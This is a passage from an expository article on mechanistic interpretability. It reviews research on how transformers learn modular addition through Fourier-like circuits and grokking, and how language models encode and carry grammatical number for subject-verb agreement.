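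Between its input and output, the network has to multiply sines by cosines. Attention can do this because a head multiplies what it copies by its attention weight. In two of the four heads, the weight and the copied content were both waves of one frequency, so the head's output contained the products that the trigonometric identities require. The other two heads mainly amplified the five waves. Most neurons also worked at one frequency. For 433 of the 512, sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

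Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, because a good fit does not show that the network depends on the fitted part. They measured the *loss*, an error score that is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. An even guess among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, and the intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than an even guess.

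Ablating frequencies in the final scores gave similar results. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values their formulas predicted. The loss rose by 3%, and accuracy did not change.

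Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, which varied between networks. Removing those frequencies made all four networks perform worse than a uniform guess.

### Grokking

The network did not use this method from the start. It learned to answer its training pairs within about 1,400 *epochs*, or passes through the training examples, but still failed on held-out pairs. Its accuracy on these pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 under the name *grokking*.

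Nanda and colleagues went back to saved copies of the network from different points in training and repeated their ablations on each.

| | Around epoch 1,400 | After epoch 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to training pairs | Right | Right |
| Answers to held-out pairs | Mostly wrong | Nearly all right |
| Effect on training pairs of removing the five frequencies | Little | Large |
| Performance with only the five frequencies | Poor | Better than the full network |

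The network answered its training pairs correctly at both times, so a tester who saw only those answers would not have noticed that the method had changed. This resembles the earlier comparison between an adder and a look-up table, but within a single network. The later method is much better understood than the earlier one. Nanda and colleagues infer that the network memorised at first because it failed on new pairs and the five frequencies did not matter then, but they did not find a separate stored entry for each training pair.

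The change inside the network was gradual. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the loss on training pairs stayed flat, but the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies to answer them. Accuracy on held-out pairs jumped only in the last stage, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the rest of the memorised solution disappeared.

The likely cause is *weight decay*, a training setting that steadily shrinks all the weights. Memorising takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while adding angles takes the same amount, so with enough examples the general method needs less weight. Consistent with this, the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. They also did not grok within 40,000 epochs when trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs, and they generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which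 Vikrant Varma and colleagues used the same idea to predict "ungrokking", and then confirmed the prediction. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when its training continues on too few examples.

Which frequencies a network settles on seems to depend partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its phases line up, and weight decay later prunes the rest.

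### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change to a network's architecture can change the method it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers that performed addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and its behaviour matched the method above, which they call the *Clock*. The other had fixed attention that weighted every position equally, so its heads could not multiply. It used a different method, which they call the *Pizza*.

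The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have their averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the average falls in. This requires absolute values, which MLP neurons can compute easily, and no multiplication. The score at frequency k is

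|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. If they are almost opposite, their average falls near the centre, where the slices meet, and the score for every answer shrinks towards zero.

With p = 7, the numbers 5 and 4 are neighbours on the circle at frequency 1, and the first factor is 0.90. The pair 6 and 3 has the same answer, but these numbers are almost opposite each other, so the factor is only 0.22. This reduces the right answer's lead from 0.38 in the Clock to 0.08. At frequency 2 the factor for 6 and 3 is 0.90, so the second circle compensates for the first. With all three frequencies combined, the right answer leads by about 1.5.

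Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. With one circle left in its embedding, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b. It reached 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference in this way. When the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

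Many networks fitted neither description, and the complete explanations cover only a minority of those that Zhong and colleagues trained. Of the one-layer transformers, 34.31% had embeddings that met the paper's strict criterion for circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods to future work.

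### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variants are versions of one abstract method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and the two sets have one number in common.

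The networks use looser sets, each made of numbers that lie close together on one frequency's circle. A neuron at that frequency activates when the answer is in its set. In the table for p = 7, frequency 1 groups the right answer, 2, with 1 and 3. Frequency 2 groups it with 5 and 6, and frequency 3 groups it with 0 and 4, so only 2 belongs to all three groups.

McCracken and colleagues tested this description on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They replaced the neurons' inputs with simple combinations of waves, and accuracy held up across a wide range of training settings. They also predicted that the number of frequencies would need to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in the Clock, Pizza and MLP networks they trained. One-layer networks without a learned embedding are an exception, because they use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues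 do not know why adding an embedding or a second layer changes this.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and question whether the Clock occurs at all. They downloaded the two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues and studied all the neurons of one frequency as a group. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the signals entering those neurons. Plotted in those dimensions, the signals filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than lying on its rim, as the Clock predicts. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

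This evidence concerns the signals that enter the neurons. Zhong and colleagues had also relied on the final scores, which do differ between the two networks. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the scores do not depend on the distance between a and b, the Pizza network measured 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. The networks may start from the same geometry and process it differently later.

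The disagreement matters more for what to call the algorithm than for whether the network has a rule, because all of these descriptions give one formula for every pair of numbers. But a more abstract description is easier to satisfy. A neuron that activates when the answer belongs to a certain set sounds much like the neuron in Llama3-8B that promotes answers between 150 and 180, which is a heuristic. To count as evidence for a rule, the neurons must together do something that a collection of unrelated heuristics would not.

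### Redundant copies

In the studies so far, researchers examined networks after forming a hypothesis about circles. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, used a more automatic method that searches for what Schiffman calls a *core*, a small subspace that is both necessary and sufficient for the task. Schiffman applied the method to three two-layer transformers that performed addition modulo 53.

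Compact cores formed around epoch 800, when the networks grokked. To find out what a core did, Schiffman fitted a linear map from its average state for each answer to its average state for the next answer up. Before grokking, the map mostly shrank the states. At grokking, it became a set of rotations, although the fitting procedure did not assume any circular structure. Rotations are what one would expect if increasing the answer by one corresponds to turning around a circle.

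When training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. When Schiffman switched weight decay off shortly after grokking, they stayed compact. The growth was in redundancy, since the number of dimensions sufficient for the task remained stable while the number Schiffman had to remove to make the network fail rose sharply. By the end, the networks used nearly all 26 frequencies that a modulus of 53 allows.

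A penalty on weights leads to more copies because it grows with the square of each weight. Suppose a network needs a total lead of 10. One frequency of strength 10 has a penalty of 10² = 100. Two frequencies of strength 5 give the same lead with a penalty of 25 + 25 = 50, and ten of strength 1 have a penalty of only 10. Schiffman's full argument allows the frequencies to contribute unequally, but the solution with the lowest penalty still uses all of them.

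The same theory predicts that networks with more available frequencies grok sooner. In Schiffman's experiments, the delay before grokking shortened as the modulus grew, and networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 did not grok within 50,000 steps. A larger modulus provides more training pairs as well as more frequencies, so Schiffman tested a modulus of 31 with extra data and found that the data alone did not produce the same speed-up.

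Weight decay alone may not be enough to cause this growth. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 40,000 epochs with the same weight-decay setting, and it ended with five frequencies. Unlike them, Schiffman also used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Nanda and colleagues' other networks, trained with dropout, used between five and nine frequencies. The dimension count is also imprecise at high values. The scores for 53 answers can depend on at most 53 directions, but the count exceeded 53 in 30% of measurements after epoch 7,000.

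### Does the network pass the working test?

The pattern is addition modulo 113, over all 12,769 pairs of inputs. The candidate for the common factor is the ten directions that encode the cosines and sines of the five summed angles. The most direct test of whether these directions account for every pair would be to rotate each angle by the amount that corresponds to adding one, and check that every answer goes up by one, modulo 113.

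The experiments of Nanda and colleagues were less direct. Their ablations measured drops in performance, which could also have come from damage to a part that only supplies other parts. Their replacement experiment is better evidence, because accuracy did not fall when they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas from one family. The formulas should have failed in any region of the 113-by-113 input grid that the network handled by a separate method, so they appear to cover nearly all of the grid.

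The network shares a computation across all pairs, as well as a variable. The variable is the ten directions, and inspecting the part of the network that produces their values shows that it forms the same products of sines and cosines for every pair. The network does keep one list, its embedding, which has a vector for each of the 113 numbers. In this the network resembles the column-by-column adder, which looks up the sums of single digits. Changing the vector for 5 would affect the 225 pairs that contain a 5, while changing the multiplication step would affect every pair.

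Specificity, by contrast, means little here, because modular addition is all this network does and no cases fall outside the rule.

Using several frequencies does not mean that the network has several rules. A single Clock frequency gives the right answer the highest score for every pair, even if only by 0.0015. Each frequency therefore covers the whole domain, just as each of the two states for the predicate F could handle all ten names. Each added frequency widens the right answer's lead.

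The Pizza is closer than the Clock to the borderline between a rule and a bundle of heuristics. One circle on its own got only about a third of pairs right, so it resembles the half-processor that handled only five names. It still seems reasonable to count the Pizza as one rule with parts of uneven strength, because the same formula applies to every pair and predicts which ones the circle will get wrong. Heuristics with conditions such as "the first number is between 45 and 49" have no formula in common.

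When a network uses every frequency equally, its scores no longer reveal its method. In the example with p = 7, each wrong answer gets −0.5 and the right one gets 3, and a look-up table could store exactly those scores. An intervention would still distinguish the network from the table. Removing frequency 1 would cut the right answer's lead from 3.5 to 1.6 for all 49 pairs, whereas changing one entry in the table would affect one pair.

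Redundancy can also make a rule harder to detect. If a network like Schiffman's spreads its answer over 26 frequencies, removing any one may have little effect, much as backup heads in GPT-2 compensated for the loss of the primary ones. Someone who removed one frequency at a time could wrongly conclude that none mattered. The same experiment would be more likely to reveal their importance if it were run soon after grokking.

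### A rule and a heuristic in the same weights

The networks above learned a general method after enough training on enough examples. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a task that networks often don't learn to solve with a general method. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. The network receives the edges as a grid of zeros and ones and has to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

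Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes each, they almost never got the whole graph right.

The general method extends paths. Each layer can combine the connections found so far, which triples the distance the network can cover, so one layer covers paths of up to three steps and two layers cover up to nine. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph in which any two connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, and that it can do no better if its weights are nonnegative. A chain of ten nodes is nine steps long, so this limit does not explain the failure on chains.

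The networks had also learned a heuristic. In a random graph, two nodes that each have many edges usually belong to the same large group, so their having many edges is a fairly good sign that a path exists between them. The heuristic fails when a graph consists of two separate clusters, each with all its nodes joined to one another, because every node has many edges but no path connects the clusters.

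In the simplified transformer, the two methods occupy the same weights but can be separated mathematically. If the network treats all nodes alike, whatever their labels, then each layer's weights have the form

W = A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J.

Here I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and ⊗ means that each number in A or B multiplies a whole copy of the matrix beside it. The I term combines information only between nodes that share neighbours, which carries out the path-extending method. The J term adds up values over the whole graph and broadcasts the totals, which produces the heuristic about numbers of edges.

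The training data determine which part grows. If a graph contains two connected nodes more than 3^L steps apart, the path-extending part cannot link them, but the heuristic may still give the right answer, so training strengthens the heuristic. Training on graphs with separate groups weakens the heuristic, because it wrongly connects nodes in different groups.

This suggested leaving graphs with overly long paths out of the training data. With that restriction, the share of weights that carried out the general method rose to nearly 100% in a simplified one-layer transformer, and a standard two-layer transformer solved the chains. The data could also be too easy. A one-layer network can cover three steps, but one trained only on graphs with paths of up to two steps did not extend the method to three.

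The proofs apply to the simplified transformer, and for standard transformers the evidence is mostly their success on new kinds of graph. Still, the study shows that a network can contain a general method without that method determining its answers. The part that extends paths may contribute to the answers for all short paths, but the heuristic can outweigh it on two chains. Whether a method determines a network's answers may therefore be a matter of degree.

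### From a closed domain to larger ones

The modular-addition networks show that ordinary training can produce a general rule, but they work on a fixed set of numbers. Every number appears in training as the first number in about 34 pairs, and the held-out pairs are only new combinations. The network has no token for 113, so nobody can test whether its method extends to larger numbers. Ordinary addition has no largest number, so a system that followed its rule would have to handle longer numbers than it had seen.

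The network also had only one task to learn. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve harder problems, and that their analysis of one small case took a great deal of manual work. Their measures of progress are specific to this task, and the team could define them only after working out the network's final algorithm.

Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary addition may develop differently. They trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at each step. The loss fell in several separate drops, each when the network learned one digit of the answer, so it seems to have learned addition in pieces. The network grokked only when they limited it to 700 examples.

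Circles are also a natural fit for modular addition because its numbers wrap around. Ordinary sums do not wrap, but their last digits follow addition modulo 10. A later section describes the wave-like codes for numbers that researchers have also found in language models.

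## Ablation and steering experiments on subject-verb agreement

English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "The key next to the cabinets" continues with "is". A network could instead match the verb to the nearest noun, which would give "are". The rule and this heuristic both give "is" after "The key next to the cabinet", so researchers can distinguish them only with sentences whose nouns differ in number. They call the intervening noun an *attractor*, because people too sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with it.

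A first-noun heuristic is harder to rule out, because "key" is both the subject and the first noun in both sentences. In 2018, Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues suggested that such shortcuts explained part of the networks' success, as did Tal Linzen and Brian Leonard. The heuristic fails on "In the old kingdom, the keys to the cabinet are", where the first and the nearest noun are both singular. It also fails in "the friend that the lawyers like", where "like" agrees with the second noun.

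Subject-verb agreement has no complete list of cases like the 12,769 input pairs of the modular-addition network, so researchers sample sentences from several constructions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that a minimal mechanism must do: register the subject's number, carry it to the point just before the verb, and favour the matching verb form. If the number passes through the same internal state in every sentence, that state is a shared variable. A shared computation would also have to include the first step, which requires identifying which noun is the subject.

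### Number units in a recurrent network

Linzen and colleagues introduced the agreement test for neural networks in 2016, and for the next few years the debate relied mostly on the networks' outputs. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examined the internal units of an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each. The network was trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text and had no special training on agreement.

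They generated sentences of seven types, from "the boy greets the guy" to sentences with a phrase and an adverb before the verb. They counted an answer as right if the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test. Two units stood out because ablating them greatly reduced accuracy, unit 988 only when the subject was singular and unit 776 only when it was plural.

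| Words before the verb | Accuracy, intact network | Accuracy without the unit for the subject's number |
|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100% | little change |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | little change |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| the boys near the car, then an adverb | 99.2% | 63.7% |

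"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Accuracy fell to about chance mainly where the attractor differed in number from the subject. In other sentences, something else in the network could still supply the answer.

The two units store number in the LSTM's memory, which follows this rule at every word:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information.

In "the boy near the cars", the singular unit's input gate opens at "boy" and then closes, while its forget gate stays close to 1, a value that preserves the unit's memory. The plural "cars" therefore cannot overwrite the stored number, which remains available when the network predicts the verb.

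The rest of the network stores number less durably. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all the other units at the moment the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. The probe stayed accurate for a few words, but its readings reversed at an attractor of the opposite number. They identified ten *short-range* units that track the number of the most recent noun. Ablating these units reduced accuracy on the easier sentence types significantly more than ablating random groups of ten.

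This network therefore contained both the nearest-noun heuristic and a mechanism that could override it. The long-range units almost always held the correct grammatical number even when the network chose the wrong verb, so some of its errors may have come from the short-range units outweighing them. Ye and colleagues' graph networks had a similar mixture, with a general method that did not always determine the answer.

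### A unit that follows the sentence's structure

Something has to control when the gates open and close, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They fit a regression to predict how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's phrases, and a small group of units had large weights. Ablating these units together lowered accuracy on sentences with an attractor, although in one condition the effect was only marginally significant.

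One of these units, 1150, becomes increasingly active from the subject to the main verb, and its activity then drops sharply. This pattern holds when adverbs, prepositional phrases or relative clauses separate the subject from the verb, including in a very long case with two intervening nouns and two intervening verbs. Of all the inputs to the number units' gates, those from unit 1150 most strongly favour keeping the old memory and blocking new information.

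The separate units for singular and plural subjects may resemble the two half-processors for the predicate F, each of which handled half of the names, but these units both take their timing from the same source. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that superficial heuristics could not entirely explain the network's subject-verb agreement.

The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than that for the number units. It comes from when the unit is active and what it connects to, because the ablation that tested the structure-tracking units removed them as a group. Earlier ablations removed every unit one at a time, and 1150 was not among the two that stood out. Lakretz and colleagues also left relative clauses out of their agreement tests and used them only to plot the unit's activity. What makes the unit active at the right words remained unexplained.

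### Two subjects at once

A mechanism with so few units should lack the capacity to track two long-distance subjects at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They first confirmed that the mechanism was not specific to one network. Across 20 Italian LSTMs, ablating an average of two units reduced accuracy to chance for plural subjects with singular attractors. Nineteen of the 20 had a leading unit with the same pattern of gates, and in seven of those a single unit stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Similar units encoded grammatical gender.

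The hard sentences resemble "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The long-range units have to store the number of "boy" until "knows", so they can't also store the number of "farmer" until "watches". That leaves the short-range units, which "fathers" overwrites. Without "near the fathers", the short-range units can handle the inner verb. The prediction was therefore that the network would fail on the inner verb, even though it is closer to its subject than the outer verb is, but only when an attractor such as "fathers" comes between the inner verb and its subject.

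The network did fail on these inner verbs, with accuracy below chance. Italian speakers who looked for agreement errors in the same kinds of sentence also found the inner verbs harder than the outer ones, but stayed above chance.

For this construction, the LSTM's behaviour looks like a heuristic, even though grammar applies the same rule to both verbs. Its below-chance accuracy on the inner verb suggests that the network was taking the number from another noun. The human errors lend some support to another explanation, that the network has the rule but too little memory to apply it twice. But if it had only lost the inner subject's number, it would be guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%.

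### Early causal studies of transformers

By 2021, transformers had largely replaced LSTMs. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues examined Transformer-XL, XLNet and five sizes of GPT-2. They used *causal mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of a change in the input among the internal parts that transmit it.

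The experiment swapped the subject's number, for example from "author" to "authors". The *total effect* measures how far this swap shifts the odds between the two verb forms. If a model favours the right form by 50 to 1 for both the singular and the plural subject, the odds shift by a factor of 2,500, and the total effect is that factor minus one, or 2,499. For GPT-2, the values were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came directly after the subject. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised them, and intervening phrases with another noun lowered them.

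The *indirect effect* of a neuron is the shift caused by replacing only that neuron's activation with its activation from the swapped sentence. When the verb directly followed the subject, the indirect effects in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL grew towards the last layers. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that these models had two mechanisms, one active only for adjacent words. XLNet showed the same pattern for every construction, perhaps because its training presents words in many different orders.

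Patterns across layers can differ between constructions even if GPT-2 finds the subject in the same way. When a verb directly follows its subject, GPT-2 predicts the verb at the subject's position. When other words come between them, attention has to carry the subject's number to a later position, and this extra step alone could explain some of the difference. The overlap between neurons is more informative. Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer and compared them across constructions. In one late layer of GPT-2 Medium, grammatically similar constructions shared more of these neurons. This partial sharing is not what we would expect from either one mechanism for all constructions or a separate mechanism for each.

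In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested whether agreement depends on the particular words. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, many times from scratch so that they could control how often it saw each verb. A system that had only memorised which subjects go with which verbs would have to guess on new pairs and would get half of them wrong. In natural sentences, BERT got 8.8% of new pairs wrong and 3.3% of the pairs it had seen. In grammatical nonsense sentences, it got 17.6% of new pairs wrong and 15.6% of the pairs it had seen.

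Verb frequency made a much larger difference. In the nonsense sentences, BERT erred 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. To confirm that frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training text, and put back controlled numbers of those sentences.

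The frequency of verb forms affected BERT's agreement in two separate ways. When both forms of a verb were rare, BERT often made mistakes, and a probe often could not identify from its activations whether the verb form was singular or plural. These errors are compatible with a rule, since BERT may apply the rule correctly but misidentify the number of the verb form. When one form was much more common than the other, BERT tended to choose the common one, although the probe could still identify the number of the correct form just as well.

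Wei and colleagues left open whether frequency overrides the rule in such cases or whether BERT has no rule there. Both are possible because a model's scores are sums. Suppose the subject's number always adds 3 points to the matching form, and a common form starts with a lead of 4. The model then chooses the common form after every subject, even though number shifts the scores by the same amount in every sentence. An experimenter who counted only changed answers would find no evidence that the rule covers that verb, but measuring the scores would reveal the shift.

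### One axis in six language models

Schiffman, who had traced the growth of redundant copies in modular addition, applied the same method to subject-verb agreement in six pretrained language models: three sizes of GPT-2, plus LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The models range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, though none is among today's strongest.

The method looks for directions in a layer's activations that are both *active*, so that they vary from prompt to prompt, and *relevant*, so that a small change along them would change the output. For agreement, the output is a single score:

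score = (logit of "are" + logit of "were") − (logit of "is" + logit of "was").

The following invented example has three directions that vary independently of one another.

| Direction | Typical variation between prompts | Change in score per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A method that looked only for variation would choose A, and one that looked only for sensitivity would choose B. Schiffman's method chooses C, because the model both uses that direction and varies it. Real activations do not separate so neatly, so the method performs the same comparison with matrices. H has one row of activations for each prompt, with the average subtracted, and J has one row of derivatives of the score for each prompt. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives

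H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ,

where Σ ranks the patterns by strength. The core is the subspace spanned by the first r columns of HᵀU.

Schiffman used 1,200 prompts in five templates, half to find the core and half to test it. In every model, one direction in the late layers had a squared singular value at least 40 times that of the next. The test score was the AUC, here the probability that the model leans more towards plural verbs after a randomly chosen plural subject than after a randomly chosen singular one. An AUC of 1 means perfect agreement, 0.5 means chance and 0 means reversed agreement.

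| Model | Intact | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Flipping reflects an activation across the average along the axis and leaves every other direction unchanged. After "The key next to the cabinets", one flip reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

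With the axis removed, the models usually favoured the wrong verb (AUC of 0.10 to 0.24, where chance is 0.5). The attractor in these prompts always had the opposite number to the subject, so a nearest-noun signal probably survived outside the axis, as it did in the LSTM's short-range units. Such a signal would also explain why all six models did better with only the axis than when intact.

Because the subject and attractor always differ in number in this design, an axis for the opposite of the attractor's number would give the same results as an axis for the subject's number. Schiffman therefore also used prompts in which the two numbers varied independently, and the axis remained both necessary and sufficient.

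Another worry is that the axis lies very close to the output. It was in layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1 and in the final layer of Gemma-2 and GPT-2 Large. At the very end of GPT-2 Large, the score is a linear function of the activations, so the method could find only one direction there. One layer earlier, where it could have found more, the second direction was still only about 1/2,500 as strong as the first. The method's limitation therefore doesn't fully explain the single dimension, but that dimension may appear after most of the computation that chooses the verb.

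Prompts also fell in a similar order along the different models' axes, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation is inevitable if every model separates singular from plural subjects, but the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for the grammatical number of both nouns.

Schiffman also steered the models while they generated text freely. Whenever "is", "are", "was" or "were" was a likely next word, the activation was pushed just far enough along the axis to reverse the model's preference between singular and plural. GPT-2 Medium wrote "all men is created equal". LLaMA-3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have" and later "we has", although neither "has" nor "have" was used to define the axis. This is good evidence that the axis represents number in general rather than a preference among those four verbs. Later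 errors in a passage are weaker evidence because a model may be continuing its own earlier bad grammar, but "have" came directly after the prompt.

### Tracing the number back from the verb

Studies from late 2026 trace grammatical number through earlier layers. Yao and colleagues reduced the agreement circuit of Pythia-1b, a small open model, to 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject's position strengthen the plural signal. The head, in layer 13, carries the signal to the position before the verb, almost entirely along one of its 256 dimensions. Eight later neurons then adjust the verb scores, five of them towards the wrong form.

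Researchers tested the circuit by swapping its activations between sentences that differed only in the subject's number, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Before the swap, the model favoured the correct verb form by an average of 3.48 on a logarithmic scale. Changing the subject itself would have moved this to −3.48. Swapping only the circuit's activations moved it to about −2.3, 83% of the way. This percentage measures how much of the effect of changing the subject the circuit accounts for.

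| Test sentences | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, the type used to find the circuit | 83% |
| Relative clause, noun as its subject ("that" + noun + verb) | 80% |
| Relative clause without its own subject ("that" + verb + noun) | 89% |
| No intervening words | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| New subject nouns | 82% |
| New verbs | 85% |
| Prepositional phrase followed by an adverb | 42% |

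The circuit was found on one construction but also works on several others, which would be unexpected if the model used a separate heuristic for each. Transferring activations between the three constructions with phrases between the subject and verb produced 72% to 97% of the full effect. Activations from sentences with no intervening words produced only 53% to 59% of it in the other constructions, which fits Finlayson and colleagues' finding that adjacent subjects and verbs are a special case.

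With an adverb before the verb, swapping the circuit no longer reversed the model's preference on average, so the circuit does not fully cover this case. Yao and colleagues suggest that the later neurons may work only when the verb would come directly after a noun phrase. If so, the model carries the subject's number in the same way but uses other neurons to turn it into a verb form.

Training also rearranged the circuit without much change in behaviour. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 carried most of the signal. The layer-13 head took over later, and the number of subject neurons needed for half the effect fell from 555 to 31. The leading head differed among ten separately trained copies of a smaller model, and in six of them it changed during training. Models that share the axis Schiffman found may therefore build it from different parts.

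Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied an even smaller relative, Pythia-70m, with *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a short list of features from a very large set. They found separate features for a plural noun, for a plural subject of the main clause, and for producing a plural verb. Removing such features from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects had the reverse effect. The matching singular features had less influence, so the model seems to mark plurals and leave singulars unmarked. Yao and colleagues' ten neurons behave similarly, since they are active for plural nouns and almost inactive for singular nouns and other words.

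### Does one computation find the subject?

The evidence for a shared number variable is strong. Flipping Schiffman's axis reverses agreement across five templates in six models, and Yao and colleagues' circuit carries number in most of the constructions they tried. It is less certain that changing this variable affects only agreement. Schiffman steered only where a relevant verb was likely, which limits side effects by design but does not show how much else would change if the axis were flipped everywhere.

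Neither study shows how a model picks out the subject. The ten neurons in Pythia-1b respond to plural nouns even when the input is only "The" and the noun, so they probably respond to a plural attractor too. If so, something else must determine which noun's number reaches the verb, and the attention of the layer-13 head is an obvious candidate. The swaps traced where the subject's number went, but they could not test whether this attention keeps the attractor's number from taking the same path, because both sentences in each pair had the same attractor. Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature for a plural main subject comes closer to explaining how a model picks out the subject, since it distinguishes a subject from other plural nouns, but many separate heuristics could supply the feature with that information.

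Most of the successful tests are also compatible with the first-noun heuristic. In all four of Yao and colleagues' main sentence types, the tested verb agrees with the first noun. But their circuit kept 85% of the full effect when the sentence began with a phrase giving a location, and one of Schiffman's templates opens with "In this ancient kingdom". These results count against the simplest version of the heuristic. Verbs inside nested clauses, where the Italian LSTMs failed, would be a harder test.

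Other work leaves the question open. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the units involved in different kinds of agreement overlap, but shared units don't necessarily perform the same computation. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models still have trouble with agreement in complex sentences that people find difficult, and suggests this may be a sign of narrower patterns or surface heuristics. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), causal studies had largely not explored how far different constructions share attention heads.

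A direct test would change which noun the network treats as the subject, instead of changing the stored number. In the LSTM, an experimenter could force unit 1150 to drop early, at "near" in "the boys near the car". If the unit controls when the number units store a value, they should then store the number of "car", and the network should choose "greets". In a transformer, the experimenter could redirect the head's attention from the subject to the attractor. If one such change made the verb agree with the wrong noun in every construction, including nested clauses, a single computation would be finding the subject in all of them. If each construction needed its own change, the models would have a shared variable for number but several separate ways of setting it.

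## Decoding and editing the board in Othello-playing models

The rules of the board game Othello determine exactly what the board should be after each move and how the next move should change it, so checking whether a single computation sets a shared variable is easier there than in English grammar.

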